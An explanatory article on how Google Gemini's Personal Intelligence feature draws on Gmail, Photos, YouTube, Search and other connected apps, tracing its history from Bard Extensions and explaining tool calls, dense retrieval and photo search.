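# How Gemini's Personal Intelligence reasons across Gmail, Photos, YouTube and Search data

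## What Personal Intelligence is and which data it uses

Personal Intelligence is an optional feature of Gemini, Google's AI assistant, that lets it use data from a person's own Google apps to answer questions. Google's *Bringing the power of Personal Intelligence to more people* (2026) gives the example of someone whose device has stopped working and who can't remember exactly which product it is. An ordinary chatbot can offer only general advice. With Personal Intelligence on, the owner describes the fault, and Gemini finds the product on a purchase receipt that the question didn't mention, then gives troubleshooting steps for that product.

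Google launched Personal Intelligence in the United States as a beta on 14 January 2026. The launch post, *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* (Woodward, 2026), named four sources of data: Gmail, Google Photos, YouTube and Search. In it, Josh Woodward, the Google vice-president who runs the Gemini app, described getting his licence plate number from one of his own photos while standing in a tyre shop. Google had offered simpler links between its chatbot and its apps since September 2023, first under the name Bard Extensions, but Personal Intelligence required a new opt-in. It is off by default, and users can connect all the apps with one tap or choose among them. Google calls the apps a user connects Connected Apps.

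At first, Personal Intelligence was available only to subscribers to Google's AI Pro and AI Ultra plans, which then cost $19.99 and $249.99 a month (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The rollout took about a week, which is probably why the launch entry in Google's *Release Notes* (2026) is dated 20 January. The feature was limited to personal accounts and still is, so people cannot use it with a work or school account. According to Google's early help page for subscribers, users also had to be 18 or over, have Gemini set to English and let Google save their Gemini activity. The feature did not work in spoken conversations or image generation.

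### Why the model needs to have the data put before it

Gemini is the name of both the assistant and the language models that produce its answers. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next, and it writes an answer by making that prediction repeatedly. It works in tokens, which are short words or parts of longer ones. In English, 100 tokens are roughly 75 words. Gemini's models also accept images, sound and video, which the system converts into tokens. The prompt is what the user types or says to the assistant, and the app can add other material to it before the model starts work. All of this has to fit into the context window, which is the amount of input a model can take in at once.

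The model does not contain a user's mail. Google trains a model and then serves the same one to everybody, and it says it does not train its models directly on anyone's Gmail inbox. Even if it did, the model would lack a flight confirmation that arrived this morning, after training ended. The model itself also doesn't keep what it processed for earlier requests. To answer a question about a hotel booking, it needs the booking in its context window along with the question.

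Until recently, users mostly had to give Gemini personal context themselves, by pasting in an email or typing out the dates and the address. At the launch, Fortune (2026) described the practical change as Gemini using its access to the apps to find a user's circumstances and preferences, so that the user doesn't have to write them all into the prompt.

A user's data is often too large for Gemini to load all at once. The Gemini 3 models that ran Personal Intelligence at its launch have a context window of one million tokens, or about 750,000 English words. If a typical e-mail is 200 words long, the window holds 3,750 e-mails, and a person who receives twenty a day would fill it in a little over six months, even without photos. Venkatachary (2026) writes in *Building Personal Intelligence*, Google's technical paper on the feature, that a user's e-mails and photos alone often exceed the window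 "by orders of magnitude", which means at least a hundredfold.

Connecting an app therefore gives Gemini permission to look up data in it, but does not load all of that data into the model. Each answer uses only the small part that the system has fetched for it.

### What each connection holds

The four names in the launch post were shorthand for a broader set of services. Google's *About personalization with Connected Apps* currently lists six groups, some of which include many services.

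| Connection | Services in the group | Data it can supply |
|---|---|---|
| Google Workspace | Gmail, Calendar, Drive, Docs, Sheets, Slides, Keep, Tasks, Chat, Meet and similar services | Messages, receipts, bookings, events, files, notes |
| Google Photos | Photos | Photos and videos, with faces, places and dates |
| Search services | Search (with AI Mode and Discover), Maps (without Timeline), Shopping, Flights, Hotels, Translate, News | Queries and other saved activity |
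| YouTube | YouTube | Videos watched and searches made |
| Contacts | Google Contacts and the contacts on a signed-in device | Phone numbers, addresses, birthdays |
| Google Wallet | Wallet and Google's payment services | Payment methods, items saved in Wallet, linked financial accounts |

In the table, "Workspace" means Gmail, Calendar and Drive in a personal account. Google also sells a product called Workspace to companies and schools, and accounts on that product cannot use Personal Intelligence.

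Gmail is probably the richest source of plain facts. Shops, airlines and hotels send confirmations by e-mail, so an inbox someone has used for years holds a fairly complete record of purchases and trips, with dates, prices and order numbers. Calendar and Drive add events and files to this record.

Google explains on its help page that it infers from a user's Photos library where they have been, what interests them and how they are related to the people who appear, and that, depending on the user's settings, it associates their face with the locations and times of photos. For this to work, Google's early instructions required users to turn on Face Groups, which sorts photos by the faces in them, and to mark which face was their own. Users also had to turn on "Estimate missing locations". Some of the places Gemini can draw on are therefore Google's estimates rather than readings from the camera,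 which matters when a question depends on exactly where someone was.

The YouTube and Search connections give Gemini access to the videos a person watched, the searches they made and the products they browsed. A user who has turned off YouTube History, or the Web & App Activity setting that saves searches, gets no personalization from that source. Gemini can still search the web or find a public YouTube video for a user who has connected neither service.

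The list has grown less since January than a comparison with the launch post suggests, because Google's help page already included Calendar, Drive, Maps and Shopping in March 2026, inside the Workspace and Search groups. The groups added since then are Contacts and Wallet. Google brought Wallet to the Gemini app on 13 November 2026 and opened it to all the app's users in the United States (Google, 2026). *Google Wallet now lets Gemini analyze your spending* (Sood, 2026) reports that the connection is optional and read-only, so Gemini can go through a person's spending or look for forgotten subscriptions but cannot move money. The connection can reach well beyond Google's own services, because Wallet can include financial accounts that the user has linked through companies such as Plaid, which connects bank accounts to apps.

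According to the help page, Gemini also receives location information, which Google takes from the user's IP address, device and content. It receives both the data and the insights that Google has drawn from them. Anything a user later adds to a connected app becomes available to Gemini without a new request for permission. Google warns that the data may touch on subjects such as race, religion and health.

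Besides data from Connected Apps, Gemini can use past chats and any standing instructions the user has written. Google's product page, *Personal Intelligence*, describes these as part of the same feature. Past chats have their own setting, so disconnecting Gmail does not stop Gemini from using an earlier conversation about an email.

### Where it is available and which model runs it

Google expanded Personal Intelligence in stages during 2026. Later in January, it added the feature to AI Mode, the conversational form of Google Search, for Pro and Ultra subscribers in the United States, with Gmail and Photos as the only sources (Google, *Personal Intelligence in AI Mode in Search*). On 17 March, Google opened AI Mode's version to free users in the United States and began doing the same in the Gemini app and Gemini in Chrome. Android Authority reported that the Gemini app's version reached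 paying subscribers in most of the world in April. AI Mode's version followed on 19 May, in 98 languages and almost 200 countries and territories, according to Engadget's *All the news you might have missed from Google I/O 2026* (2026). On 23 November, Stein (2026) announced in *A more tailored Google Search that's uniquely yours* that AI Mode would also connect to Wallet, Drive and the Gemini app. Wallet came first, and Schenck (2026), in *Google Search AI Mode adds Wallet Personal Intelligence*, expected the other two within weeks.

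As of September 2026, Google offered Personal Intelligence in the Gemini app to eligible adults worldwide except in the European Economic Area (the European Union, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), Switzerland, the United Kingdom and Nigeria. The product page gives no reason for the exceptions and no longer mentions a paid plan among the requirements. For AI Mode, Engadget gives a figure of almost 200 countries and territories but does not list them, so the figure does not show whether the European Economic Area is included.

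Google said in January and again in September that Personal Intelligence works with every model a user can select in the Gemini app. Those models have changed several times since the launch, and the current generation is Gemini 4. Pro and Ultra subscribers have had Gemini 4 Argon since 13 October (Google, *Gemini 4 Argon comes to the Gemini app*, 2026). Ultra subscribers can also use Gemini 4 Carbon, which Keverenge describes as Google's most capable model (*Google rolls out Gemini 4 Carbon to AI Ultra subscribers*, 2026).

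People on the free plan no longer choose their own model. Google moved them to automatic selection in October, according to *Free Gemini users now on 'Auto' models as app adds thinking levels* (Li, 2026). Since 12 November the system has been able to pick Gemini 4 Hydrogen for them, which *Introducing Gemini 4 Hydrogen* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) presents as a model for everyday use. Hydrogen also became the default in AI Mode for all users on 12 November, according to *Google Makes Gemini 4 Hydrogen The Default Model In AI Mode* (Southern, 2026).

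We can fairly safely infer that Personal Intelligence works with the Gemini 4 models, although Google's statement about the choice of models is slightly older than their arrival in the app. It is less certain how much of Venkatachary's technical account still applies, because he was describing the system as it ran on Gemini 3. His January figure of one million tokens for the context window still holds, at least for Hydrogen, the model that free users may now get. 凤凰网's *谷歌发布Gemini 4 Hydrogen* (2026), a Chinese news report on the launch, gives the same figure for the window that Hydrogen offers developers.

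## How it differs from Google's earlier app connections

Google's chatbot could read a user's mail more than two years before Personal Intelligence launched in January 2026. Fortune wrote at the launch that Gemini could already retrieve information from a user's apps, and could now also reason across it and offer insights unprompted. That is roughly right, but Google added these abilities gradually from 2023 on, and some of what looks new in Personal Intelligence is fairly old.

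Part of the confusion comes from the term "cross-app", which can mean three things. It can refer to how many apps a single request can reach, whether the user or the model decides to look in them, or whether the model draws conclusions from the data as well as fetching it. These can vary independently. For example, an assistant that searches five apps on command and lists the results leaves all the decisions to the user. An assistant can also work out a person's tastes from their old chats without reaching any other app.

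| Stage | Apps one request can reach | Who decides to look in personal data | What the model does with the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bard Extensions (September 2023) | One, but several in a conversation | The user | Mostly finds and summarises it |
| Search-history experiment (March 2025) | Search | The model, after the user picks a special mode | Infers interests from it |
| Upgrade for prompts involving several apps (March 2025) | Several | Usually the user, who lists the steps | Mostly finds it and passes it from app to app |
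| Automatic use of past chats (August 2025) | None outside Gemini | The model | Infers interests from it |
| Personal Intelligence (January 2026) | Several | The model | Finds details and infers preferences |

### Bard Extensions and the Grand Canyon trip

Bard Extensions, which connected the chatbot to other Google services, launched in English on 19 September 2023, about five months before Google renamed Bard to Gemini. Google turned on Maps, YouTube, Flights and Hotels by default because they supplied public information. Users had to connect Gmail, Docs and Drive themselves, since those held their own content.

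Google's launch example for these extensions used several apps in one conversation, although a common account has them working with one app at a time. In *Bard can now connect to your Google apps and services*, Pinsky (2023) described a user planning a trip to the Grand Canyon who asks Bard to get the dates that suit everyone from Gmail, look up flights and hotels, show directions to the airport in Maps and find YouTube videos of things to do there. Bard could also use the results of one step in the next. According to 9to5Google's *Bard Extensions let Google access your Gmail and Docs* (2023), once Bard had found information in a user's mail, it could use it to search for flights without the user typing it in again.

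Android Faithful reported in January 2025 that Gemini could still use only one extension per request, so someone who wanted to text a friend directions to the nearest coffee shop had to ask for the coffee shop first and then make a separate request for the message. Google removed the limit on 22 January 2025, giving the example of a prompt that asks Gemini to find high-protein lunch recipes and save them to a note. Pinsky's wording is compatible with a per-request limit, because a conversation can contain many requests.

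Unlike with Personal Intelligence, the user in the Grand Canyon example named every step and where to look for it. Only Gmail held anything personal, since anyone could have looked up the flights, directions and videos. Combining one private source with several public ones is much easier than working out how a photo and a receipt are related.

### Who chose the app

Gemini was already choosing some tools automatically by May 2024. According to Google's help page at the time, Gemini picked the extension itself for public services. If a user asked for nearby coffee shops, for example, it sent their location to Google Maps without being told to use Maps.

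Gmail, Docs and Drive worked differently, because users had to ask explicitly for something from them in every new conversation. They could mention "email" or "documents", or type an @ sign and select the app. Venkatachary calls this older approach "explicit information retrieval" and gives an @Gmail request as his example. Users didn't have to repeat this for follow-up questions, so a parent who had asked for a summary of recent emails from Harper elementary school could then just ask when pajama day was.

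Google also advised people to include keywords from the message or file they wanted. This works well for someone who remembers roughly what an e-mail said, but less well for someone who doesn't know that the answer is in their inbox.

Bard's app connections sometimes failed even when the user named the app. In September 2023, a VentureBeat tester asked Bard for the best deals on Google Flights from San Francisco to Los Angeles, and Bard drafted an email explaining how to search for fares by hand. When the tester asked for the key points of a document in Google Docs, Bard replied that it did not have enough information.

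### Finding an e-mail and drawing conclusions from one

Jack Krawczyk, then Google's director of Bard, told Kevin Roose of The New York Times that the extensions mostly retrieved and summarised information and that they might fail on harder prompts. In Roose's test, which Jordan News reprinted, Bard managed simple jobs such as summarising an e-mail. Roose then asked it to analyse all of his Gmail and name his biggest psychological issues.

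Bard told the tester that he worried about the future, and quoted an email in which he had supposedly written that he was afraid of failing. He had never sent it. Bard linked to a newsletter containing a review of a book about Elon Musk, but the quoted sentence was not in the review either. This was one person's test on launch day, and the request would have been hard for any system, but it shows that Bard could find a real item in an inbox and still invent its contents and author.

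The early model also had a small context window. According to Google, the free version of Gemini was limited to 8,000 tokens until July 2024, enough for about thirty typical e-mails, minus the space the conversation took up. In May 2024, Gemini also couldn't read e-mail attachments, spreadsheets or pictures in Drive. The small window can't fully explain the weak analysis, because paying subscribers got a window of one million tokens that same month, twenty months before Personal Intelligence arrived.

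Google showed a model drawing a conclusion from personal data in May 2024, but only within a single app. Ask Photos was a planned feature that would let people ask questions about their photos. In Google's (2024) example, a driver at a parking station has forgotten their licence plate number. Ask Photos finds the cars that appear often in the driver's library, works out which one is theirs and gives the number. Woodward's tyre-shop story about his own licence plate is nearly the same.

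### Several apps in one prompt

Once Gemini could use several extensions in one prompt, it needed to plan the order of the steps. For this, Google used a "thinking" model, trained to break a request into steps before answering. On 13 March 2025, Citron announced in *New Gemini app features, available to try at no cost* that this model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, could now work with more apps and check its progress through a request.

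His example was a single prompt that asked Gemini to look up an easy cookie recipe on YouTube, add the ingredients to a shopping list and find nearby grocery stores that were still open. Gemini has to transfer the ingredients from the recipe to the list and treat the store search as a separate task. The user has already decided what would be useful, and the only personal information Gemini needs is their location.

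In the same announcement, Google promised to connect Gemini to Google Photos within weeks for adult users of Ask Photos in the United States. Gemini would be able to build a travel itinerary from the places in someone's recent holiday photos, or tell them when their driver's licence expired. Answering the licence question means retrieving a date from the user's data. Building the itinerary requires a bit more, since Gemini has to recognise the places and put them in a sensible order, but the user has still told it which photos to use.

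### The Search-history experiment

On the same day, Google released a separate experiment that ran on the same model. According to *Gemini gets personal, with tailored help from your Google apps* (Citron, 2025), the user chose "Personalization (experimental)" from the model menu and gave Gemini permission to use their Search history. Gemini then analysed each prompt and judged whether the history would improve the answer. If it wouldn't, Gemini was supposed to not use the history.

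The suggested prompts were quite unlike the cookie request. They included where to go on holiday this summer and what new hobby or job to learn. Search history doesn't contain the answers to these questions, so Gemini had to infer from past searches what the user might like. The user did not have to mention those searches.

The model in the experiment therefore already did two things that people associate with Personal Intelligence. It decided when personal data was relevant, and it drew conclusions from that data. It could also use past chats and facts that the user had asked Gemini to save, but Search was the only Google app it could draw on. Citron expected Photos and YouTube to follow "in the coming months".

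The user also had to make part of the decision in advance by choosing a mode. Google listed the experiment and the multi-app upgrade as separate entries in the model menu, so users apparently had to choose between an assistant that could determine when to use their history and one that could use several apps in sequence. Google did not explain whether the personalization mode could also use the other apps.

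### What past chats added

Gemini also went from using past chats only on request to using them automatically. From November 2024, subscribers could tell Gemini facts and preferences to remember. From 12 February 2025, they could also ask it to look back at an earlier conversation. 9to5Google's *Gemini app rolling out ‘Temporary Chat’ and ‘personal context’* (2025) noted that they had to ask each time.

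The version that Google began releasing on 13 August 2025 was on by default and picked up preferences from earlier conversations without the user having to ask. Google's *Gemini adds Temporary Chats and new personalization features* gives the example of a user who has discussed how the characters in a favourite comic book develop their powers. If the user later asks for a birthday party theme that is "unique to me", Gemini might suggest one based on their favourite character.

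The party theme was based on an inferred preference, since the user had talked about a comic book but had never asked for a party about it. Gemini had only its conversations with the user to draw on. Past chats can show that a person likes a comic, but not that they bought tickets to a comic convention, unless they mentioned it. Venkatachary accordingly lists past chats among the features that personalised "a specific product". In March 2026, Google started renaming the feature "memories".

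### Close relatives in late 2025

Two features from November 2025 came closer still to Personal Intelligence. Deep Research, a mode in which Gemini investigates a question at length and writes a report, had until then worked mainly from the web. Google's *Gemini Deep Research can now connect to your Gmail, Docs, Drive* (2025) announced that it could also draw on Gmail, Drive and Google Chat. For instance, it could start a market analysis from a team's brainstorming documents, e-mail threads and project plans. This was fully reasoning across several private sources, but the user chose which ones to include, as The Decoder's *Google's Gemini Deep Research feature now taps into Gmail, Drive, and Chat* reported.

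Gemini Agent, which Google opened to Ultra subscribers in the United States on 18 November, left more of the choice of apps to the model. It broke a task into smaller steps and used apps such as Gmail or Calendar if the task required them. But it was an experimental tool for long tasks, and most people who asked Gemini an ordinary question never used it.

### What "basic information retrieval" means

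Many people had already connected Gmail or Photos to Gemini when Personal Intelligence launched. According to a footnote in Woodward's launch post, those connections would stay on with limited features, "like basic information retrieval", until users chose to switch. If they began setting up Personal Intelligence, Google would turn off the old connections and let them choose again which apps to connect.

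Google has not published a list of what the limited connections could do. The closest thing is a comparison on its help page in March 2026. Google wrote that Gemini had previously been "great at finding info" in the apps, and that with Personal Intelligence it could also understand how information in different apps was related, give more personal answers and handle complex, multi-step requests. The last item slightly undersells Google's earlier work, because Citron had advertised multi-step requests a year before.

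"Basic" most likely refers to the kind of request Bard Extensions introduced, where a user asks for something in an app and Gemini finds or summarises it. In early 2026, two people who both had Gmail connected to Gemini could therefore ask the same question and get quite different answers, because only one of them had switched.

The footnote gives no reason for asking users to connect their apps again. One plausible reason is that fetching an e-mail on request requires a smaller permission than working out a user's tastes and family relationships from the whole inbox. Google's 2023 promise not to train Bard on Workspace content may be another reason, since Google does train on some excerpts and summaries that Personal Intelligence uses.

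### One prompt in three designs

Suppose that someone types "recommend tyres for my car" and nothing else.

Gemini did not look in Gmail unless the user asked it to, according to the May 2024 help page. The rest of this account of 2023 is a reconstruction. Bard would probably have given general advice about tyres or asked what the car was. The user could have written "find the latest e-mail from my garage and tell me which car it is about", and then asked for tyres to fit that car. This would have failed if the garage had put the details in an attached invoice, because Gemini could not read attachments even in 2024.

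In 2025, the result would have depended on the mode. In the Search-history experiment, Google documents that Gemini would check whether past searches could help. We infer that if the user had often searched for repairs to one model of minivan, Gemini might have assumed that they owned it and recommended tyres to fit. That assumption is risky, because people also search for cars they are thinking of buying. With the upgrade for several apps, and once Photos was connected, the user could probably have asked Gemini in one prompt to find their car in their photos, look up the tyre size and list nearby shops. Google described each of these abilities but never this combination. From August, Gemini could also have used any earlier chat about the car.

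Woodward describes using the 2026 design to ask about tyres for his family's 2019 Honda minivan. Gemini suggested one option for daily driving and another for all weather conditions, referring to family road trips to Oklahoma that it had found in Google Photos, and added ratings and prices. Later it searched Gmail to identify the van's trim, the exact version of the model. Woodward doesn't quote his prompt or make clear whether he told Gemini what car he had, so it is an inference that Gemini could have answered without being told. The inference is reasonable because Venkatachary lists finding tyres for a user's "specific car make and model" among the things the feature can do proactively.

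The road trip example shows the difference best. A patient user of the 2023 design could have got Bard to find the car, but hardly anyone who needs tyres would think to tell an assistant to look through their holiday photos. When users have to name the source, an answer can only draw on sources they already realise are relevant.

### What was new in January 2026

Most parts of Personal Intelligence extended earlier work. Gemini could already fetch details from mail and photos, use several apps in one prompt, judge whether personal data would help and infer preferences. Google says on its product page that Gemini analyses a prompt to determine whether the user's instructions, past chats or connected apps could be helpful, which is almost what Citron wrote about Search history in 2025. In June 2026, Google was still telling users that they could use the older method of typing @ to specify an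 app.

Personal Intelligence brought all of this into ordinary chats. A user who had turned it on could ask a question without choosing a special mode or naming an app, and Gemini could draw conclusions from several private sources together. It also drew on a wider range of private data, including YouTube watch history, whereas the 2023 YouTube connection found public videos. Fortune's remark that Gemini could already retrieve information from "these apps" therefore overstates its earlier access to YouTube history, and is true of Search history only because of the 2025 experiment.

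Venkatachary writes that Google also built a new system, the Personal Intelligence engine, to handle retrieving data from several sources at once and to give more helpful answers. He credits Gemini 3 as well, which came out two months before the launch and was better at using tools and at understanding things like family relationships. His paper includes no test of the old connections against the new ones on the same questions, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the engine rather than the better model.

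## How Gemini decides to look and searches the apps

Venkatachary explains Personal Intelligence with the example of a user who asks Gemini for a list of restaurants near their hotel on an upcoming trip. The request doesn't include the city, the dates or the hotel's name, and it doesn't mention Gmail. By his account, the model identifies the details it needs from several Google products: the hotel reservation, the flight's arrival time, and the user's dining history and saved places. It looks for the trip in recent e-mails and for signs of what the user likes, such as past restaurant reservations. Then it recommends places near the hotel.

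His account of the example is less than a page long. Google has described the underlying techniques in more detail elsewhere, mostly for outside developers who build on its models. Those descriptions make it possible to reconstruct the likely steps, but the Gemini app may not work in exactly the same way.

### Judging whether a question is personal

Before searching, the system has to decide whether personal data would help. This is easy for the restaurant request, because "my hotel" can only refer to something in the user's own life, and for a question about the capital of Portugal, which needs no personal data.

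Many prompts make it less clear whether Gemini should look at personal data. 9to5Google's *Gemini rolling out ‘Personal Intelligence’ beta* lists some prompts that the app suggested to new users. In one, the user asks what fun surprise they should treat themselves to tomorrow. Gemini could reasonably answer with a general list of treats or an idea taken from their YouTube history. In another, the user specifies which data to use, asking for five YouTube channels that match their cooking style based on grocery receipts in Gmail, Search history and watch history.

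Google's wording fits two designs. A small separate program could sort prompts first and send general questions down a quicker route, or the main model could read every prompt and decide whether to request a search. Venkatachary writes that "the system" distinguishes general queries from complex personal requests, which could describe either design. On its product page, Google attributes the decision to Gemini, which could mean the assistant or the model.

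Woodward wrote that Google trains its systems to understand that they can locate a user's licence plate number when asked, not to learn the number itself. This training uses data such as prompts and responses, after Google has taken steps to filter or obfuscate personal data. Google has not published which prompts it treats as personal in training, who or what labels them, or how heavily it penalises an unnecessary search compared with a missed one. The balance between those penalties probably has a large effect. If Google mainly penalises missed searches, Gemini will search the inbox at the slightest hint and include irrelevant details in its answers, but if Google mainly penalises unnecessary searches, people who turned on the feature to avoid generic answers will keep getting them.

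The way a user phrases a request can also affect whether an assistant looks. In *Lost in the Request*, Chen, Dutt and colleagues (2026) rewrote tasks for AI assistants in different styles without changing what the user wanted. When they replaced the direct request with a hint, an observation or a stated need, the success rate of OpenAI's gpt-5.6-terra fell by 22.4 percentage points on ToolTalk, a test of conversations that require tools, from a baseline of 52.7%. On a set of office e-mail tasks, it fell by 10.7 points from 90.7%. The assistants mostly failed by leaving out necessary actions, and they did not take noticeably more wrong ones. Chen and colleagues did not test Gemini. If it behaves similarly, a user who remarks that they have no idea where to eat near the hotel is less likely to set off a search than one who asks for a list of restaurants.

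### How a tool call works

A language model produces text and cannot open an inbox itself. It can search one through a tool call, in which the model writes a request in a fixed format and another program carries it out and returns the result to the model. Google's developer guide, *Function calling with the Gemini API*, describes this process in four steps.

1. The developer describes each available tool to the model, with its name, its purpose and the inputs it needs. A tool for searching mail might need a query and accept a range of dates.
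2. The model receives the user's prompt along with these descriptions. It either answers directly or returns the name of a tool, a value for each input and an ID for the request.
3. The surrounding program runs the tool. The model itself never does.
4. The program sends the result back to the model with the same ID. The model uses it to write an answer or to make another call.

In the second step, the model often has to turn loose wording into exact values. In one of Google's examples, the user asks to dim the lights to "a romantic level", and the model returns a brightness of 25 out of 100 and a warm colour. For the restaurant request, Gemini would have to turn "upcoming trip" into terms a mail search can use, perhaps "booking confirmation" and a date range.

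A model can make several calls at once or one after another, and planning the restaurants probably takes both. The searches for the hotel booking, the flight and earlier restaurant reservations are independent, so they can run at the same time. The search for nearby restaurants has to wait until Gemini has the hotel's address.

Venkatachary says the model searches "agentically", which usually means that it chooses each step based on the results of earlier ones. If the first search returned two hotels in different cities, Gemini could check the flight to see which city the user will visit first, or look for a cancellation. Venkatachary's own example doesn't include a follow-up search like this, but the process in the developer guide allows for one.

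In Venkatachary's diagram, the Personal Intelligence engine is between the model and the apps. Gemini therefore appears to send its requests to the engine, which fetches the data from Gmail, Photos and the user's other connected sources. Google has not published the names or inputs of the engine's tools, or any limit on how many searches Gemini can make for one question.

### Finding a booking that never mentions a hotel

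The simplest way to search mail is to look for particular words, but this fails when the user and the sender chose different ones. A word search for "hotel" would miss a confirmation that gives a check-in time for "your stay at Casa do Rio" without using that word, but dense retrieval can still find it.

This kind of search relies on an embedding model, a program that turns a piece of text into a list of numbers called a vector. Texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. *Gemini Embedding* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the embedding model that Google built from Gemini and presented in March 2025. The model first produces a vector for each token, taking into account the tokens on both sides. It then averages these vectors and converts the average into a single vector of 3,072 numbers that represents the whole text.

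Google trained the model on pairs of questions and passages that answer them. Later in training, it added a third item to each pair, a passage that resembles the right one but doesn't answer the question. For someone looking for a hotel booking, this might be a newsletter about hotels in the same city. Training moves the question's vector closer to the right passage and further from the wrong ones.

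Lee and colleagues measure closeness by cosine similarity, which depends on how nearly two vectors point in the same direction:

sim(x, y) = (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

The dot product x · y is the sum of the products of the numbers at matching positions in x and y. The length of x, written ‖x‖, is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The similarity is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

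The individual numbers in a real vector have no simple meaning. But suppose a vector has only three numbers, which measure how much a text is about lodging, travel and shopping.

| Text | Lodging | Travel | Shopping | Similarity to the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question: "hotel for my upcoming trip" | 4 | 3 | 0 | |
| E-mail: "Your stay at Casa do Rio is confirmed. Check-in from 3 p.m." | 3 | 4 | 0 | 0.96 |
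| E-mail: "Hotel-quality towels, 40% off this weekend" | 1 | 0 | 5 | 0.16 |

For the booking, x · y is 4 × 3 + 3 × 4 + 0 × 0 = 24. Both vectors have a length of 5, so the similarity is 24 / 25, or 0.96. For the towels, x · y is 4 and the lengths are 5 and about 5.1, so the similarity is about 0.16. A search for the word "hotel" would return the towels and miss the booking, while dense retrieval puts the booking first.

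Lee and colleagues note that a program can compute vectors in advance. When a question comes in, the program only has to convert it to a vector and compare it with the stored ones, which is much faster than rereading the inbox. Google has not said whether it keeps a vector for every message in a connected account. On its help page, Google warns that deletions or changes in a connected app may take days to affect a user's experience in Gemini. This suggests that Gemini works at least partly from data Google prepared earlier, although that data could be stored insights about the user rather than vectors.

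Venkatachary writes that retrieval in Personal Intelligence builds on Google's research on dense retrieval, "such as Gemini Embeddings". This is good evidence that the feature uses dense retrieval, but it doesn't show which embedding model it uses.

Google has not disclosed how it ranks the results either. It could sort them by cosine similarity. In *Building with Gemini Embedding 2*, Löber, Loher and colleagues (2026) suggest that developers add a second pass, in which the model makes up an answer to the question and the program ranks the first results by their similarity to it. For the trip, Gemini would invent a booking confirmation and rank the real e-mails most like it first. A system that searches personal data might also favour recent items, or messages from people the user often writes to. Each method could put a different e-mail at the top, and Gemini may never read the ones further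 down.

### Where exact filters do better

Similarity of meaning is the wrong test for some searches. The confirmation of last year's stay at Casa do Rio would have almost the same meaning as this year's, differing mainly in the dates. Similarly, changing one character in a booking code makes it refer to something else but may hardly change its vector.

Gmail already has exact filters for such cases. Users can search by sender's address, by date range ("after:2025/01/01 before:2025/05/01") or for emails with attachments ("has:attachment"), and can combine these filters. Gemini could use them through a tool call, though Google hasn't said whether it does.

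Gmail's date filter goes by when a message was sent, and people often book hotels months ahead. In Venkatachary's example, Gemini looks for the trip in "recent emails", which would miss an early booking unless Gemini then widened the search. A Calendar event would be more useful here because it gives the date of the stay.

Keyword search can also work well on e-mail when the question contains distinctive words. For *EnronQA*, Ryan, Xu and colleagues (2025) used language models to generate 528,304 questions about 103,638 e-mails from 150 inboxes at Enron, the American energy company. They revised any question that did not single out its e-mail from similar ones, which favours names and other specific terms. Such questions suit BM25, a standard keyword method that gives more weight to rare words, but a person who only half remembers an e-mail will ask something vaguer.

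Chen and colleagues found that keyword search became much less reliable when they surrounded 400 of the Enron questions with chatter and unrelated context. With BM25, the share of questions for which the right e-mail reached the top five fell by 28 percentage points, and answer accuracy fell by 26. That share barely changed with SPLADE, a search method that uses a trained model to weight each term. Longer padding made the BM25 results worse. Padding may affect Gemini less than it affected BM25 in this test, because the model writes its own search query in a tool call and can leave out the chatter.

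### Photos, videos and past searches

A photo of a restaurant meal usually contains no text to compare with a question, so Gemini needs other ways to find it. One example is Google's Ask Photos tool, which PetaPixel's *Gemini-Powered ‘Ask Photos’ Brings an AI Assistant to Google Photos* covered on 14 May 2024. According to Google's *Ask Photos*, the tool first plans a search that can combine places, people and dates with broader ideas such as "themed birthday party". Gemini then studies the photos it finds, reads any text in them if necessary, and picks the most relevant. Searching first narrows the library, so Gemini has to examine only some of the photos closely.

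A search for people depends on how the user has labeled faces in Google Photos. According to Google's *Use Ask Photos for photos, information & assistance*, users can give each face a name and a relationship, such as "Mom" or "Sibling". Without a label, Ask Photos would have to work out from the photos alone which face belongs to the user's sister. Google has not said how much of Ask Photos it reused in Personal Intelligence, but both features require the user to identify their own face.

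Nguyen, Singh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Personal AI Agent for Camera Roll VQA* that a simple image search for "my car" returns every car in the library, whoever owns it, because appearance is easier to search for than ownership. They collected more than 31,000 photos from 50 people and built an assistant to answer questions about the photos. To caption each photo, the assistant's captioning model also used a profile picture of the owner and the photos taken just before. A caption could then record that the owner was taking a selfie with their partner, whereas a generic caption would mention only a woman and a man. The assistant could search the captions with little computation and open the photos themselves when it needed more detail.

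One of their example questions is what the user ate after watching a space shuttle launch. To answer it, an assistant has to find the launch, note the time, and look for food in photos taken afterwards. A single search for similar images would not be enough. Gemini could use the same approach for the restaurant request, finding earlier trips by place and date and then looking for meals in those photos.

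Embeddings can also cover images. On 10 March 2026, *Gemini Embedding 2* (Choi and Duerig, 2026) announced a model that converts text, images, video and audio into vectors that a program can compare directly. A description such as "grilled sardines on a terrace" can then match a photo that has no caption. Google's earlier Gemini Embedding model handled only text, and the new one came eight weeks after Personal Intelligence launched. So the original version of the feature must have searched photos by some other method, unless Google was already using the new model internally.

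YouTube and Search data is mainly a record of what the user did. An entry may contain only a time and a few words, such as a search query or the title of a video they watched. On an early help page for subscribers, Google gave the sample question "What did I search for last month?", which takes little more than a date filter to answer.

Working out someone's tastes from the same lists is harder. A single search for ramen shows little, because the user might have been looking on a friend's behalf, but thirty over a year show a good deal. Gemini therefore has to gather many weak pieces of evidence.

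Searches that return only the best few matches work well for finding a booking, but not for listing everything. Venkatachary acknowledges that if a user asks for a summary of last month's activities, Gemini might have information about only a fraction of them. The user may not notice what is missing, because an incomplete summary can read as smoothly as a complete one.

### Speed against depth

Each round of searching takes time because the model has to write the call, wait for the results and read them before choosing its next step. Google therefore tries to reserve this slower process for questions that need it. According to Venkatachary, general questions skip the personalization and get a faster response. For more personal ones, the app may show a "Personalizing" or "Personal Intelligence" notice while Gemini retrieves the data and reasons over it. The notice indicates that the system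 treated the question as personal. Its absence is weaker evidence that the system treated the question as general, since Venkatachary says only that the notice may appear.

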